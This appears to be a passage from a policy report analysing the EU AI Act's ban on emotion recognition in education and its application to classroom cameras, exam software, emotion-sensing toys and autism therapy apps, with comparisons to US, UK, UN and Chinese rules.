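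The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data, to match the rest of the Act. If the Court of Justice disagreed, the ban would also cover software that infers pupils' emotions from their writing.

The Act also separates visible behaviour from emotion, much as action units do. Software counts as emotion recognition if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only reports a smile. A vendor can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "angry attitude". The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it doesn't cover a system that warns a tired driver.

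It is unclear whether a school may use software that shows how often each pupil smiled and leaves the teacher to decide who was happy. Detecting smiles is exempt only if nobody uses them to identify or infer emotions, so the answer probably depends on what the school does with the counts.

### The ban in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both the companies that make the software and the schools that use it.

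Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 44, one of the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs. They had serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, citing its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues assessed these three criteria in their 2019 review, which the European Commission cites in a footnote. Lawmakers also wrote that the software can discriminate and intrude on privacy, and that pupils and workers are in a weak position to resist it.

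The Act has no exemption for accurate software or for consent. A vendor that proved its software labelled emotions accurately still couldn't sell it to a school for monitoring pupils. Ruling out consent avoids the problem of parents agreeing on a child's behalf, but it also prevents a family that wants the monitoring from having it at school.

The Commission interprets "education institutions" broadly, to cover public and private institutions, pupils of any age, online teaching and admissions tests. However, it describes these institutions as normally accredited and able to award certificates, so it is less clear whether the ban applies to a nursery or a private tutoring centre. Trainee actors and teachers may use emotion recognition in role-play if the results can't affect their assessment.

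The medical and safety exceptions are narrow:

- A therapeutic use must involve a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that the device meets EU requirements.
- Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud.
- The use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and the school must consider whether something less intrusive would work.
- The school can't reuse the data for another purpose.

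The ban's exception for medical and safety uses doesn't cover general monitoring of wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with learning. According to the European Commission, it doesn't cover systems meant to detect depression or burnout in schools and workplaces either. So the ban applies to some of the distress detection that supporters consider the best reason for using the software on children.

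### The rules everywhere else

Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is "high-risk" under the Act, which means it is legal but subject to special requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give several examples. A smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. So is a system that measures players' excitement or frustration to improve a game. An AI companion that converses in text isn't specifically high-risk, but it could be if it also infers emotions from voice or video calls.

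The maker of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight, and use training and test data that meets quality standards. The data must represent the people the system is intended for. A company that tested a toy for five-year-olds only on adult faces would seem to break the rules.

The Act requires makers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but it doesn't specify what counts as a correct emotion label. A company could presumably declare its system's accuracy on actors' expressions, and parents could mistake that for how accurately it identifies their child's feelings.

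Article 50 also requires deployers of emotion recognition to tell everyone exposed to it, including children, that it is in use, by the first exposure at the latest. Deployers use a system under their own authority, while providers develop or sell it. The European Commission's (2026) *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* gives the example of a computer game that shows a message before it starts, telling players that it records their faces and captures their emotions. Article 50 doesn't require deployers to explain why they use emotion recognition, although data protection law may. Telling people also doesn't make an illegal use legal.

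| Rule | Where it applies | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | Permitted uses by organisations and professionals | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | Permitted uses, including those under the medical and safety exceptions | 2 December 2027 |

### A classroom camera

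The European Commission says that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention. This ban would therefore cover the Hangzhou school's cameras and the boredom detector that Intel and Classroom Technologies were developing.

The Hanwang camera is harder to classify because it reported behaviour, such as listening or sleeping. This article probably allows detecting that a pupil is asleep, since sleep is a physical state. Turning posture into a weekly "focus" percentage looks much more like inferring attention. A system not covered by the ban would still have to comply with data protection law.

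The ban applies to how a school uses an AI product, whatever the product was sold for. If a teacher gave a general AI model a video of a lesson and asked which pupils looked bored, the school would probably be breaking the law.

Whether homework software can legally use emotion recognition depends on whether a school requires it. The Commission gives the example of an online language app with emotion recognition, which people may use privately but a school may not require its students to use. By the same reasoning, a parent in the EU could subscribe to a platform like 4 Little Trees, but a school couldn't set homework on it with the emotion recognition switched on.

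### An online exam tool

A university may use software that tracks where students look during an online exam, for example to detect that they are reading from unauthorised notes. The ban applies if the software also detects anxiety or emotional arousal. The European Commission makes the same distinction for software that detects students talking to each other during online lectures.

Exam software that is legal under this rule still has to follow others. The Act classifies systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour as high-risk, so their makers will have to meet the requirements that start in December 2027.

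### A toy at home

The Act's ban on inferring emotions covers schools and workplaces but not homes, so a toy used at home may infer a child's emotions from their voice or face. Such a toy would be high-risk. A toy that only responds to a child's words, as Gabbo seems to, doesn't count as an emotion recognition system under the Act.

Toys also have their own EU safety law, and AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it acts as a safety component. A mood detector that only changes what the toy says probably wouldn't count as one. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy's summary of the draft guidelines, gives the similar example of AI that recommends music in a connected toy. A mood-detecting toy would still be high-risk, because all permitted emotion recognition is.

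It is less clear who has to tell the child. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers, so parents have no legal duty to inform their child or a visiting friend. A company that analyses the child's voice on its own servers may well be a deployer, like the company behind the computer game in the Commission's example. If so, it couldn't rely entirely on buyers to warn visitors, as Miko's privacy policy does. But if all the analysis happens inside a toy that the parents control, there may be no deployer at all. Processing data on the device protects children from leaks, but it could also mean that nobody has to inform them.

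The Act also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, if it distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission notes that commercial emotion recognition can fall under this ban. A toy that detected a child's loneliness and used it to push a subscription might be banned, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely. Making a child reluctant to stop playing might not meet that threshold.

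### An autism therapy app

The European Commission lists support for students with autism as a permitted medical use of emotion recognition in schools. It also says these systems could help students and employees understand other people's emotions, which was the purpose of Superpower Glass.

The product must be a CE-marked medical device, so a school that used an ordinary autism app from an app store would probably be breaking the law, even if the app was identical to an approved one. The US "breakthrough" status that Cognoa received for Superpower Glass wouldn't meet this requirement, because it isn't a European approval. The school would also have to limit the product's use to what is strictly necessary. Using glasses to label every classmate's expression all day would be harder to justify than using them in a few supervised sessions.

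The school ban doesn't apply at home or in a clinic, so a family could legally use the same unapproved app, though it would be high-risk. If the camera also captures a therapist's face, the workplace ban might apply, because the therapist is at work. The Commission accepts that medical systems may incidentally capture staff if the deployer has safeguards and staff don't suffer for it. Superpower Glass deliberately labelled therapists' expressions, so it doesn't fit that description well, although its purpose was to help the child, not to assess the therapist.

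### What changed in 2026, and who enforces the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but didn't change the ban on emotion recognition or the duty to inform people. It added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

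The important change for children's products is that the high-risk requirements for emotion recognition will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Lawmakers said the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance weren't ready.

The delay may have effects beyond 16 months, because a system already on the market when the requirements start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches an emotion-sensing toy in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

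A company that breaks the school ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The analysis also describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a state school might face only an order to stop using the system.

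There appears to be no published fine or order under the emotion recognition ban so far. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor share enforcement. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission expected enforcement of the prohibitions to begin in August 2026, a year and a half after they took effect. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about whether schools are complying, since vendors may have withdrawn their products or nobody may have checked for violations.

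### Is the EU ban too narrow or too broad?

The most obvious criticism of the ban is that it applies in schools but not at home. Lawmakers justified it partly by the weak link between faces and feelings, which is just as weak at home. They also cited pupils' lack of power, but a four-year-old has even less power over a toy company than a university student has over a lecturer. A company can record a child's moods at home for years if it has a legal basis for processing the data.

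A defender could reply that a family can put a toy away, whereas a pupil can't leave the classroom, and that a ban at home would stop parents from using the technology for a child who can't speak. These are fair arguments against a total ban, but they don't explain why toy makers should have until the end of 2027 to meet basic requirements on testing and risk.

Others may think the ban goes too far, because it prevents schools from trying tools that could find distressed pupils whom teachers miss. The exclusion of depression detection is the strongest example, since depression is a medical condition and the Act has a medical exception. But none of the school products described earlier has been shown to do this, so pupils seem to lose little from the ban for now. They would lose more if researchers developed a system that worked, and the Act requires the prohibitions to be kept under review.

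The distinction between biometric data and text is harder to defend. The ban doesn't cover software that infers anxiety from a pupil's essays, though such software can reveal as much as a camera can. General AI models have made this kind of analysis easy, and pupils now type much of their work.

### The United States

The main US federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires children's online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule adds biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information, but only those that can be used to recognise an individual, such as voiceprints and facial templates. The FTC had proposed including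 any data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, which might have covered mood scores, but dropped that wording from the final rule.

A label such as "sad" is not a biometric identifier under COPPA, but the FTC said when it proposed the changes that the rule can cover inferred data if a company combines it with other personal information, such as the child's name. A toy company that stores a mood history in a child's account would therefore normally need a parent's permission. A recording of a child's face or voice is personal information in itself.

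COPPA doesn't require parental consent for a voice recording that a company uses only to answer the child's request and then deletes immediately. A company that also analysed the recording to track the child's mood would probably need consent. But once a parent consents, COPPA doesn't forbid emotion recognition, so it is much weaker than the EU's school ban. For toys, its protection depends on that consent, which critics consider doubtful.

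Some states have begun to regulate AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires them to have a procedure for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Companies can detect such expressions from users' words, so neither law requires them to analyse a child's face or tone of voice.

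### The United Kingdom, the United Nations and China

The UK has no equivalent of the EU ban and relies on data protection law. In October 2022 the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about using emotion analysis, which it considered immature and potentially discriminatory. It said it had not yet seen emotion AI that met data protection requirements. The warning did not ban the technology, so a British school could still try to justify using it.

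In 2021, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child went further than the EU on one point by calling on countries, in its General Comment 25, to prohibit the use of "emotional analytics" to promote products and services to children. The ban would apply at home as well as at school, and would cover a toy that used a child's mood to sell a subscription. The comment isn't binding, and the United States has never ratified the treaty it interprets.

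China's facial recognition rules, in force since June 2025, require a parent's or guardian's consent to process the facial information of a child under 14. But they define facial recognition as using a face to identify a person, so they might not cover a classroom camera that scored expressions without identifying anyone. China's general privacy law would still apply to data about identifiable pupils.

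China is moving in the opposite direction from the EU on humanlike AI. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers would also need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Such drafts often change before they become final.

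The EU treats detecting a child's emotions as a risk, while the Chinese draft treats it as a safeguard. A company could comply with both by looking for signs of distress in the text of a conversation, which isn't biometric data under the AI Act. If it analysed the child's voice instead, its toy would be high-risk in the EU, and schools there couldn't use the feature to monitor pupils.
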